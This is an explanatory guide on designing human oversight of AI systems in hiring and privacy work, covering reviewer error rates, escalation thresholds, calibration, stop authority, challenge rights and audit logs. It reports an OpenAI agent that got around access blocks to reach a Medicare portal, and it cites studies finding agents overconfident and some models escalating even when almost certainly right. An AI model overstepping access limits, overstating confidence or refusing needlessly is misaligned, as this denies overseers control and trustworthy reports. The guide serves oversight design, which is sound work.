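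It also treats both kinds of error as equally harmful, which they often aren't. When reviewers check only rejections, missing an error denies a strong candidate the chance of a job, while wrongly overriding a rejection takes up an hour of an interviewer's time with a weak candidate. If the employer treats the missed error as five times as bad as the wrong override, review is worthwhile whenever more than about 0.7% of rejections are wrong. In other cases, the wrong override can be the worse error. If a privacy officer removes a redaction that the agent got right, the former employee receives a colleague's medical details, and the disclosure can't be undone.

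### Judging before seeing the AI's output

An organisation can improve review by raising d or lowering f. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, lists practical ways to do this. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves, not to test legal compliance, but most of it suits any employer. The checklist omits one promising measure, which is to have the reviewer make a judgement before seeing the system's. That measure appears only in the EDPS's 2025 report.

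The reviewer reads the application, records "interview" or "reject", and only then sees the AI's score. They can change their mind but have to give a reason. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which three forcing designs reduced over-reliance on AI more than simple explanations did. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

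Later results are less favourable. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also made people rely less on the AI when it was right, so it raised both d and f in the formula. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric risk assessments with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that people can also become attached to a mistaken first view.

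The method also removes most of the time the AI saves, since the reviewer has to read the whole file. An employer could use it for only a random share of cases and measure how often reviewers switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes such switches as a way to measure automation bias separately from ordinary human error.

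### Time and workload

The EDPS wants a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and breaks after demanding decisions. Reviewing the 9,500 applications outside the top 500 at ten minutes each would take one person about a working year. An employer that allows ten six-hour days for this work leaves the reviewer about 23 seconds per application.

Research on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. At Jobindex, the candidates who got the most attention from recruiters were also the most gender-balanced group, though the attention may not have been the cause.

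Volume targets can weaken human review more than a shortage of time does. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated demands for welfare repayments, staff were formally responsible for checking the debts. According to the EDPS, many of them approved notices without a proper review because management set volume targets. The same is likely to happen in an HR department that rewards reviewers for clearing the queue.

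### Source data, explanations and confidence scores

Reviewers need to see the evidence as well as the AI's account of it. The EDPS asks for plain-language summaries of the system's reasoning and for every decision to be traceable to its grounds. Summaries alone can mislead reviewers. In an experiment described in the EDPS's 2025 report, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. An explanation that links "four years' experience" to the exact lines in the CV meets that condition, unlike a fluent paragraph about the candidate's "limited seniority".

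Agents make human review harder because much of their work never appears in the output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote software. The participants ran tests and inspected results, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

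A privacy officer who reviews the reply to the former employee should therefore see which systems the agent searched, what terms it used and what it discarded, and should be able to run their own search. The Jobindex results also suggest this, since recruiters did best in the part of the work where they looked beyond the AI's list. However, the EDPS also wants the interface to hide sensitive data that the review doesn't need.

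The checklist also calls for a confidence score next to each output. A score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs marked "90% confident" turn out to be right about nine times in ten. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* explains that the probability a language model produces for each piece of text is not the probability that its conclusion is correct. An employer can check the calibration against cases that experienced staff have already decided. An employer that can't do this should leave the score off the screen, because a meaningless "97%" will discourage reviewers from looking further. Neither of the two experiments on biased recommendations tested confidence scores.

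### Two independent reviewers

The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on people. The reviewers can work one after the other or separately at the same time. The 2025 report favours separate reviews for avoiding bias, since a second reviewer who can see the first one's conclusion may simply adopt it.

A second reviewer does not automatically improve the result. It depends on the rule for disagreements, as the earlier figures show if each reviewer detects 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs:

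| Rule | Error rate after review, system wrong 5% of the time | Error rate after review, system wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Two reviewers, an equally good third decides if they disagree | 1.9% | 0.8% |

If either of two reviewers can override the system alone, they catch more of its errors but introduce so many new ones that the total rises. Having a third person settle disagreements fixes this with little extra work, because the first two would disagree in only about 6% of cases when the system is wrong 5% of the time. The checklist calls for a formal tie-break procedure.

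All of this assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently. Two people who read the same persuasive AI summary will often make the same mistake, so the real gains will be smaller than the table shows. The employer could reduce this overlap by showing the AI's output to only one of them.

### Planted errors and practice without the system

An organisation needs to know d and f to use the formula, but it can't learn them from ordinary work, because nobody records the errors that everyone missed. It can learn them by planting errors. In airport security, for example, software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable intervals, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS says this keeps people alert and helps them learn. Its checklist recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions, with a record of each reviewer's accuracy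 and speed.

An employer could add an invented application from a strong candidate to the queue and give it an undeservedly low score. A privacy team could plant an unredacted medical note in a practice bundle. To estimate f, the test also needs cases where the system is right. The EDPS says these tests must not affect real people, so an invented applicant must never take a real applicant's place on a shortlist.

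Small tests measure a reviewer's detection rate only roughly. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Pooling results across a team before drawing conclusions about any one person therefore makes sense. Planted errors should also resemble real ones, since a reviewer who spots an absurd score may still miss a subtle omission.

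The EDPS also recommends occasionally testing reviewers' decisions without the system and rotating reviewers between tasks, because people who only ever check a machine's work may lose the skill they need to check it. The checklist cites no evidence for this, and the closest examples are indirect. In the Air France crash of 2009, the autopilot disengaged and the pilots failed to recover from a stall, partly because they lacked training in flying without it. In recruitment, Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

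Employers could easily arrange practice without the system, though, by having recruiters assess a batch of unscored applications one morning a month. The results would also show how well recruiters do alone, which an employer needs to know to tell whether the AI has made them better or worse.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Many organisations track how often reviewers overrule the system, which the EDPS suggests as a performance indicator. This rate is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this could reflect justified trust but also raises doubts about whether the officers were using their own judgement.

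The expected override rate is ed + (1 - e)f. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewers from the earlier example override 4.9% of its outputs, and 3.9% of the final decisions are wrong. If a system is wrong 30% of the time, and its reviewers detect only one error in ten and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs, they override 4.4% of all outputs, and about 28% of the final decisions are wrong. A manager who sees only the override rates would think the two processes were similar.

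A high rate is ambiguous too. The system may be bad, in which case the EDPS says it should not be in use until someone fixes it. Reviewers may also be following their own prejudices, as some of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did. The rate can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first and then drifted back.

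The override rate is more informative when combined with other measurements, such as how many planted errors reviewers catch. If reviewers rarely override the system but catch most planted errors, the system is probably good, but if they miss the planted errors too, they are rubber-stamping. The employer should also record the direction of overrides and which groups of applicants benefit from them.

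### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the rules expect of them, yet their presence makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable, so agencies deploy it without fixing its underlying problems. Green would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before deploying it.

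The EDPS largely agrees. It warns that relying on people as the final safeguard can legitimise defective systems, and it recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment. It would reject some tools, including emotion recognition in recruitment, however closely people supervise them.

Employers have a similar incentive to add a human to the process, even one who catches very little, because job seekers prefer it. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which job seekers chose between hypothetical hiring processes. Compared with AI deciding alone, a human decision after AI suggestions raised a process's chance of being chosen by about 29 percentage points. A right of appeal added about 16 points and a bias audit about 7.

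The same experiment supports a reply to Green. Job seekers placed about the same value on appeals, opt-outs and audits when the system made more errors, so they apparently wanted these for reasons beyond correcting mistakes. Wilson and colleagues found that AI bias spreads easily to people, but they still oppose removing people from hiring decisions, because people bring flexibility, accountability and moral judgement.

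Another response is to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will fail, which Johann Laux calls "institutionalised distrust". His proposal, as the EDPS describes it, includes rotating overseers, having several people decide together, and testing the oversight and publishing the results. Laux accepts that this wouldn't make AI systems free of risk, and the EDPS adds that it may fail where the organisation's norms are biased.

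Green's claim that people can't oversee these systems effectively fits the CV-screening experiment well and Jobindex less well. An employer can find out which its own process resembles by running planted tests before launch. Green's demand for that kind of proof is compatible with most of the replies, and it is the part of the argument an employer can act on most directly. If the tests go badly, an employer in Paris has to improve the review or stop using the system, because article 22 still requires human involvement unless an exception applies.

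## Escalating cases to a human

Human review can only correct mistakes in cases that reach a reviewer. A case can be escalated in three ways: the AI system refers it, a reviewer or operator refers it, or the affected person requests a review. An organisation needs all three. For example, a rejected applicant may be the only person who knows that the software misread a date on their CV.

### Fixed triggers

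The EDPS warned in its 2025 report that automated systems don't reliably hand unusual cases over to people. A system that detects high uncertainty may still continue unless its designers gave it an explicit way to stop and pass the case on. One of the report's examples is Babylon Health's symptom checker, part of a GP service in the UK's National Health Service. In 2018 the health regulator raised concerns that the checker had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks.

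The simplest safeguard is a fixed trigger, a rule that sends a case to a human whenever a certain condition holds, however confident the system is. A company answering the former employee's request might set triggers for these situations:

- the files contain a child's data;
- the agent proposes to refuse the request or withhold something;
- identity details conflict, for example because the request came from an email address the company has never seen;
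- the next step would permanently delete data.

Software can enforce an escalation trigger tied to an action. If the agent's account has no permission to delete records or send a refusal, a person has to do it. A trigger tied to content is less reliable because something has to recognise the content first. A date-of-birth field makes a child easy to identify, but an employee's emails to a manager about a custody dispute also contain a child's data, and no field marks those emails.

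### Setting a confidence threshold

Many ordinary cases won't match any fixed trigger, and the system will get some of those wrong too. If it can estimate how likely each output is to be right, the organisation can escalate those that fall below a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm errors do and how much time reviews take.

Let c be the probability that an output is right, L the cost of an error, R the cost of a review, and d, as before, the share of errors that reviewers detect. Without review, the expected cost of an output is (1 - c)L. With review, the organisation pays R and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is R + (1 - c)(1 - d)L. Escalation is worthwhile when the second figure is lower, which simplifies to:

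```
(1 - c) x d x L > R

or, equivalently,

c < 1 - R / (d x L)
```

Suppose a wrong redaction costs £400, a review costs £8 (ten minutes at £48 an hour), and reviewers detect 60% of errors. The threshold is then 1 - 8/240, or about 96.7%. At 95% confidence, a review saves £12 on average, which is more than it costs, but at 98% it saves only £4.80.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a reviewer who never misses an error, which would put the threshold at 98%. If the reviewer detects only 30% of errors, the threshold falls to 93.3%. Worse reviewers should receive fewer cases because there is little point in paying for reviews that miss most errors, but it is usually better to improve the reviews.

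The formula also leaves out the cost of reviewers overriding correct outputs. If they override 2% of correct outputs, and each mistake also costs £400, the threshold falls to about 93.5%.

The hardest number to choose is L. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built an escalation system for content moderation and valued an error by the customers the business would lose. By that measure, a review cost about 64% as much as an error. An employer that valued hiring errors this way would set L close to zero, because wrongly rejecting an applicant costs it almost nothing that it can see. L has to include the harm to the applicant. Nobody can price that harm exactly, but the employer can try several values and see how much the threshold changes. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold is 86.7% if L is £100 and 99.7% if L is £4,000.

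If the law requires meaningful human involvement in a decision, a person has to review it even when the confidence score is 99.9%. Confidence thresholds are therefore most useful for steps in the "run and sample" class, such as sorting documents by relevance. In the "approve first" class, reviewers can use them only to identify cases that deserve a longer look.

An agent's confidence should also refer to the whole case. If an agent takes ten steps and gets each one right 97% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 74% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Each step would pass a 96.7% threshold, but the whole case would fall far below it.

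### Testing calibration

The formula only works if the confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the system is right. If the system overstates its confidence by ten percentage points, an output marked 96.7% is right only 86.7% of the time. The system sends that output through without review, even though an £8 review would save £32.

To test calibration, an organisation needs several hundred cases that experienced staff have decided without seeing the system's answers. It runs the system on them, groups the outputs by stated confidence, and counts how many in each group were right. The results might look like this:

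| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 400 | 352 | 88% |
| 80% to 95% | 150 | 117 | 78% |
| Below 80% | 50 | 31 | 62% |

In this invented example, even the top group is much less accurate than 96.7%. The organisation shouldn't rely on that group's scores to let its cases through without human review, even though the scores would look reassuring.

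Two numbers help compare systems. The calibration gap is the average stated confidence minus the accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A system that is 90% confident scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a system gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually estimates.

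However, averages can hide large errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan applications and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some online comments. An employer should therefore test each type of case separately, such as CVs with career breaks or those translated from another language.

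Testing a strict threshold also takes many cases. Three errors among 100 outputs are compatible with a true error rate from under 1% to over 8%. With 30 errors among 1,000, the range narrows to about 2% to 4%.

### How well language models know when they are wrong

Recent tests give little reason to trust a model's stated confidence without checking it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how sure they were of each answer. Guessing at random among four options and always reporting 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. The best two models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, but five models did worse than random guessing. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones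 from the same family, but one of the newest models had the worst score.

Agents do worse, at least on difficult tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 hard programming tasks, then asked agents built on the same models how likely each solution was to work. Those using Google's Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% success on average, but the actual rate was 22%. The figures were 73% and 35% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex, and 61% and 27% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's confidence also exceeded its success rate on all five sets of tasks.

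An organisation can correct a system's overconfidence with a simple rescaling based on past results. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the GPT-5.2 Codex estimates, the calibration error almost disappeared. But to help choose which cases to escalate, a system must also score its good outputs higher than its bad ones, and rescaling can't make it do so. For example, a system that is right 35% of the time and reports 35% for every case is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing between cases. In the same experiment, the probability that a successful solution had received a higher score than a failed one was between 51% and 58%, depending on the model. Random scores would give 50%.

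Asking the agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. It also seemed to help two of the three models separate good solutions from bad ones, though the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Consulting a second model may help less than hoped. When the agents judged the tasks in advance, all three models predicted the same outcome 87% of the time, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

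Newer models have since overtaken the ones in these tests, and reading a CV is easier than repairing a large program, so the exact gaps won't carry over to HR or privacy work. But they do show that an employer has to measure calibration on its own cases, and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

Other signals may be better than the confidence a model reports. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have a fairly accurate internal signal of whether they are right, but their stated confidence barely reflects it. Using that signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models rarely have. In a more accessible approach, Bachar and colleagues trained a separate, much simpler model to predict the main model's errors from features of its output, including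 the probabilities of its possible answers. This approach needs past cases with known answers, as the calibration test does.

It is also better not to let the model decide whether to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate their predictions were likely to be and asked them whether to act or escalate. One model tended to act once its accuracy passed about 53%, while others tended to escalate even when they were almost certainly right. Neither size nor model family explained the difference. Telling the models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation helped mainly when they also reasoned at length. An employer can avoid this inconsistency by having ordinary software compare a tested score with the threshold.

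### Cases that never escalate

When a system fails to escalate a case, nothing appears in anyone's queue. For example, a supplier's update might rename the date-of-birth field and break the trigger for children's data. The privacy team would notice only that it received fewer cases.

A privacy team can find escalation failures by regularly submitting an invented request with conflicting identity details and checking whether it reaches a person. It can also count how often each trigger fires and investigate when a count drops to zero. If the system crashes, runs out of time or cannot read a file, the case should go to a human by default.

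Escalating too many cases causes a different problem, because reviewers run out of time. If 30% of the 10,000 applications fall below the threshold, reviewers have 3,000 cases to read, or 500 hours of work at ten minutes each. A team with 250 hours will halve the time it gives each case or let the queue grow. Ten minutes is probably too low, since the system handles the easy cases and escalates the harder ones. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote, in work that the EDPS report cites, that automation leaves people with the tasks that designers couldn't automate.

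Reviewers can also use the formula to order their queue, starting with the cases where (1 - c) x d x L is largest, so that a likely error about a serious matter doesn't wait behind hundreds of minor doubts. If the queue still grows, the employer should slow the agent down or add reviewers. It can also raise its tolerance for errors, but a manager should make that choice openly and record it, because otherwise tired reviewers will make it themselves by approving cases without checking them properly.

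### Who receives a case, and by when

Reviewers and operators also need to escalate cases that they lack the knowledge or authority to decide. The EDPS's checklist includes documented roles and escalation procedures. In practice, these procedures should name a person and a deputy for each kind of problem.

Bachar and colleagues separate cases where the evidence is unclear from cases where the policy is unclear. They send cases with unclear evidence to senior reviewers, and use cases with unclear policy to change the policy or the model. This distinction works well outside content moderation. If a recruiter can't tell whether a scanned certificate is genuine, a more experienced colleague may be able to. If nobody has decided whether freelance work counts as experience, a senior recruiter's answer would settle one application, but the next recruiter would face the same question.

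| Problem | Who should receive it |
|---|---|
| The evidence is unclear or contradictory | A senior reviewer |
| The policy doesn't cover the case | The manager who owns the policy |
| The file contains legal advice | The company's lawyers |
| The same error keeps appearing | The agent's owner |
| Personal data has gone to the wrong person | The incident lead, with the DPO advising |

Legal 500 reports that the ICO, in its October 2026 call for evidence, suggested registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. If an agent has no owner, a reviewer who spots a recurring error may have nobody to tell except the supplier's help desk.

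The person who receives an escalated case must be able to change the outcome. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS report, the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

The time limit for answering an escalation should depend on how long the organisation has before its legal deadline. If an agent escalates a question about the former employee's request on day 20 of a one-month deadline, the company will miss the deadline if its lawyers take their usual two weeks. The system should show the recipient the legal deadline and pass the case to the deputy if the recipient doesn't respond in time. It should never approve a decision just because time has run out. If a rejection takes effect because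 the manager who received it didn't respond within 48 hours, no human has been meaningfully involved.

### Ties and the authority to stop the system

Reviewers will sometimes disagree with each other or with a system's high-confidence output. The EDPS checklist includes a tie-break procedure for both situations, with escalation to senior management where necessary. Until the disagreement is resolved, the organisation should choose the option it can reverse. This means keeping a disputed applicant under consideration, or withholding a disputed document while sending the rest of the bundle.

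Some problems are too large to fix one case at a time. Suppose a recruiter notices that the software has rejected three strong applicants who had all taken career breaks. Overriding those three decisions does nothing for other applicants with career breaks, whose rejections may be about to go out. The checklist says that operators should be able to pause or halt the entire system if they suspect a systemic problem, without fear of reprisal. It calls this "stop-the-line" authority, a phrase from factory work.

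Staff will use their authority to stop the system only if stopping it is practical. The stop control has to hold back unsent messages and suspend the agent's access to other systems, and it should work without the supplier's help. The team also needs a manual process, because a privacy officer with 40 requests due this week will hesitate to stop the only tool that can process them. A sensible rule is that any reviewer may stop the system but only its owner may restart it, after someone has found the cause.

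Reviewers with formal authority to override a system may not use it in a hostile workplace. According to the EDPS report, some local managers in the Polish employment service discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An organisation can check for this by having a junior reviewer stop the system in a drill and observing how managers react.

### When a mistake is also a data breach

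If an agent sends the former employee a colleague's medical note, the company has probably suffered a personal data breach. Article 33 of the GDPR, which the UK has kept, requires a controller to notify the regulator of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights at risk are exempt. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. A processor, such as the redaction supplier, must inform the controller of a breach without undue delay.

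The 72 hours include weekends, so a reviewer who notices the medical note on a Friday afternoon can't leave it for the next team meeting. Reviewers tend to think of mistakes as quality problems, so they need a very simple instruction to tell the incident lead immediately if personal data has reached the wrong person. The incident lead and the DPO can then work out whether the law requires notification.

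A case in Australia shows how notice can arrive late at several stages. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, which was researching medical spending as part of an internal test, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

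- 19 June: the agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally after a retrospective review.
- 10 September, 2.42 am: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public.
- 11 September, 2.12 pm: the agency's staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox.
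- 14 September: after a weekend, they begin to verify the report.
- 15 September: they confirm the vulnerability.

The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the gap between discovering the incident and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI took at least 29 days. The GDPR avoids this problem by letting a controller notify first and provide the details in stages.

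Services Australia lost time too. If a 72-hour deadline had started when the email arrived, almost half of it would have passed before anyone read the message, and the rest would have run out over the weekend. European regulators usually count the 72 hours from when the controller is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, but they expect it to investigate promptly. The agency had a routine for checking the inbox daily, but nobody was responsible for reading urgent warnings as they arrived. Many organisations run their privacy and HR mailboxes the same way.

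The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have required notification under the GDPR. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, report that the portal held aggregated data on healthcare use and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. They also quote Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, as saying that the agent met blocks and found a way around them. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Still, the episode suggests that being denied access should be another fixed trigger for any agent that searches company systems to stop and ask a person.

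### The affected person's right to challenge

Everything so far depends on the organisation noticing its own mistakes. The law also lets the affected person start a review of a solely automated significant decision. In the UK, article 22C of the UK GDPR requires four safeguards, which the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance, explains:

- information: the organisation tells the person about the decision and how it reached it;
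- representations: the person can give their side and supply facts that the organisation missed;
- human intervention: the person can have a human review the decision, with the possibility of changing it;
- contest: the person can challenge the decision.

People will often make representations, request human intervention and contest a decision all at once. A rejected applicant might write, "Your system says I have four years' experience, but I have seven. Please have someone look again." The organisation must act on this message without undue delay and within one month. It can extend the deadline by two months if the request is complex or the person has made several requests.

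The ICO distinguishes human intervention from the human involvement that keeps a decision from being solely automated. Intervention happens after the decision, at the affected person's request. Spot checks can't replace it, since the affected person doesn't initiate them.

Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new UK provisions are not retroactive. An applicant whom a system rejected in January 2026, a month before the provisions took effect, has to rely on the old article 22.

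When an automated decision rests on contractual necessity or explicit consent, article 22(3) of the EU's GDPR gives people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a specific law authorises the decision, that law must itself provide suitable safeguards.

### The explanation that people are owed

People can't contest a decision effectively if they don't know the reasons for it. The leading EU judgment on this point is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The little that Dun & Bradstreet told her suggested that her credit was very good, and it declined to explain further, citing trade secrets.

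The Court ruled that the GDPR's right of access includes a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a controller can't satisfy the duty by handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the woman how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the controller believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally ruled out access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

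The words "actually applied" are a problem for anyone using a language model to screen applicants, because the model's explanation of a rejection, however fluent, may not describe what produced the score. A safer method than forwarding that explanation is to change one fact in the application, such as the years of experience, run it again several times, and see whether the result changes. If seven years would have led to an interview and four did not, the applicant learns something useful that they can check against their CV.

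From December 2027, applicants in the EU should also be able to use article 86 of the AI Act. It covers significant decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk system, if the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even if a human made the final decision. It does not apply where EU law already provides the same right. The Act's exception for older systems also seems to apply, so applicants screened by an older system may not have this right.

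| | UK GDPR, article 22C | GDPR, article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated and significant | Solely automated and significant | Significant and based on a listed high-risk system, even if a human decides |
| How the person gets it | The organisation must provide it | By making an access request | By asking the organisation that used the system |
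| What it must explain | The factors behind the decision, any profiling, and the effect on the person | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### What a fresh review requires

Suppose the applicant with seven years' experience asks for a review, and an HR assistant runs the CV through the software again. The software misses the same three years because they are in a section it cannot read, and the assistant confirms the rejection without anyone having examined the applicant's complaint. A person who reads only the software's summary would make the same mistake.

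According to the ICO, the reviewer needs access to all the relevant data and the original facts that the system used, and must also consider any new evidence from the person. The ICO expects the same training and authority as for review before a decision, and wants the organisation to keep a record of the review. For the rejected applicant, a fresh review could work like this:

1. The employer gives the case to someone who took no part in the original decision.
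2. The reviewer reads the original CV and the applicant's message before seeing the software's score.
3. The reviewer decides whether the applicant should have an interview and writes down the reasons.
4. Only then does the reviewer look at the score and find out where it went wrong.
5. The employer tells the applicant the result and, if the applicant was right, offers the interview.

The legal limit for dealing with a challenge is one month, but if an employer fills the job in three weeks, it can offer someone whose challenge succeeds after that little more than an apology. It can avoid this by resolving challenges before the final interviews or by keeping a few interview places free.

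The ICO also wants organisations to analyse the results of these reviews, because frequent changes to decisions may indicate a fault in the system. If 40 of the 9,500 rejected applicants ask for a review and ten of them deserve an interview, the employer can't assume that a quarter of all the rejections were wrong, since people with good reasons are more likely to complain. But if six of the ten had work experience in the section that the software cannot read, the employer should find and review every other application with such a section.

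## Keeping audit logs that can reconstruct a decision

An employer may learn that its software cannot read one section of some CVs. It can identify the other affected applicants only if it recorded which parts of each application the software processed. A company has a similar problem when a regulator asks in March why its November reply to a former employee left out an email. By then, the agent may be running on a different model, and the privacy officer who approved the reply may have left.

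### What to record

One way to judge a log is to give it to someone who took no part in a case and ask them to reconstruct the decision. They should be able to find out:

- what the system did, including searches that led nowhere;
- which data it used and where it sent any of them;
- under whose authority it acted;
- which model version, instructions and tools it was running;
- what the human reviewer saw;
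- how long the reviewer took and what they changed.

Writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University recommends that every agent leave a lasting, searchable trace of its plan, each tool call (one use of an outside program, such as a mailbox search), the kinds of data involved, where the data went, and every change to stored information. Navaie also recommends showing model and tool versions alongside the trace, so a privacy team can connect a change in the agent's behaviour to a software update.

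That covers the system but includes little about the reviewer. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that many serious failures come from confusion about roles, delegation and oversight, which ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't capture. It proposes also recording when authority passes between the system and a person, when a human was supposed to check, and who was responsible for the final decision.

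The paper also proposes that the log compare the system's declared role with its observed one. This could expose the problem the ICO found among employers that called their tools decision support. If the declared role is "recommends" but reviewers accepted 9,497 of 9,500 rejections after four seconds each, the declaration is wrong. The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring workflow and a real dispute over an Air Canada chatbot, neither of which tests it in a working HR department.

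The log has to contain the system's actual output, because running the case again later may not reproduce it. A language model can give different answers to the same input, and suppliers withdraw old versions of their models.

### An example entry

Suppose the agent handling the former employee's request finds an email, with a team rota attached, in which a colleague complains about them in confidence. The agent proposes to withhold both. Withholding is an "approve first" step, so a privacy officer decides.

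| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Case and entry | Request 312, entry 4,817 |
| Time of proposal | 17 November 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Agent | Reply agent 2, registered to the privacy manager |
| Authority | May search and propose; may not withhold or send (access policy, version 7) |
| Versions | Model build of 28 October; instructions version 12; mailbox tool version 3.1 |
| Data searched | HR grievance mailbox, for the requester's name and staff number; 212 results, 9 kept |
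| Document | Email 93 and its attachment, with a hash of each |
| Proposed action | Withhold both |
| Ground | Would reveal information about another person, who has not agreed |
| Agent's stated reason | "Confidential complaint by a colleague" (unverified) |
| Escalation | Fixed trigger: the agent proposes to withhold something |
| What the reviewer saw | Both documents in full, the proposed action and the ground; no confidence score |
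| Reviewer | R07, authorised to decide on withholding |
| Time spent | Opened at 14:05; email on screen for 3 min 10 s, attachment for 50 s |
| Decision | Withhold the email; release the attachment |
| Reviewer's reason | The attachment is a rota that the requester received at the time |
| Effect | Attachment added to the reply at 14:10; email left out |
| Hash of previous entry | b940 |
| Hash of this entry | 52fa |

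In practice the software would write several linked entries, because the proposal comes hours before the review and nobody should edit an entry once it exists. The hashes are short codes that make later changes detectable.

The log's record of searches is the field most likely to explain a missing email. If it shows that the agent searched only the grievance mailbox, an investigator knows that the agent never looked in the line manager's.

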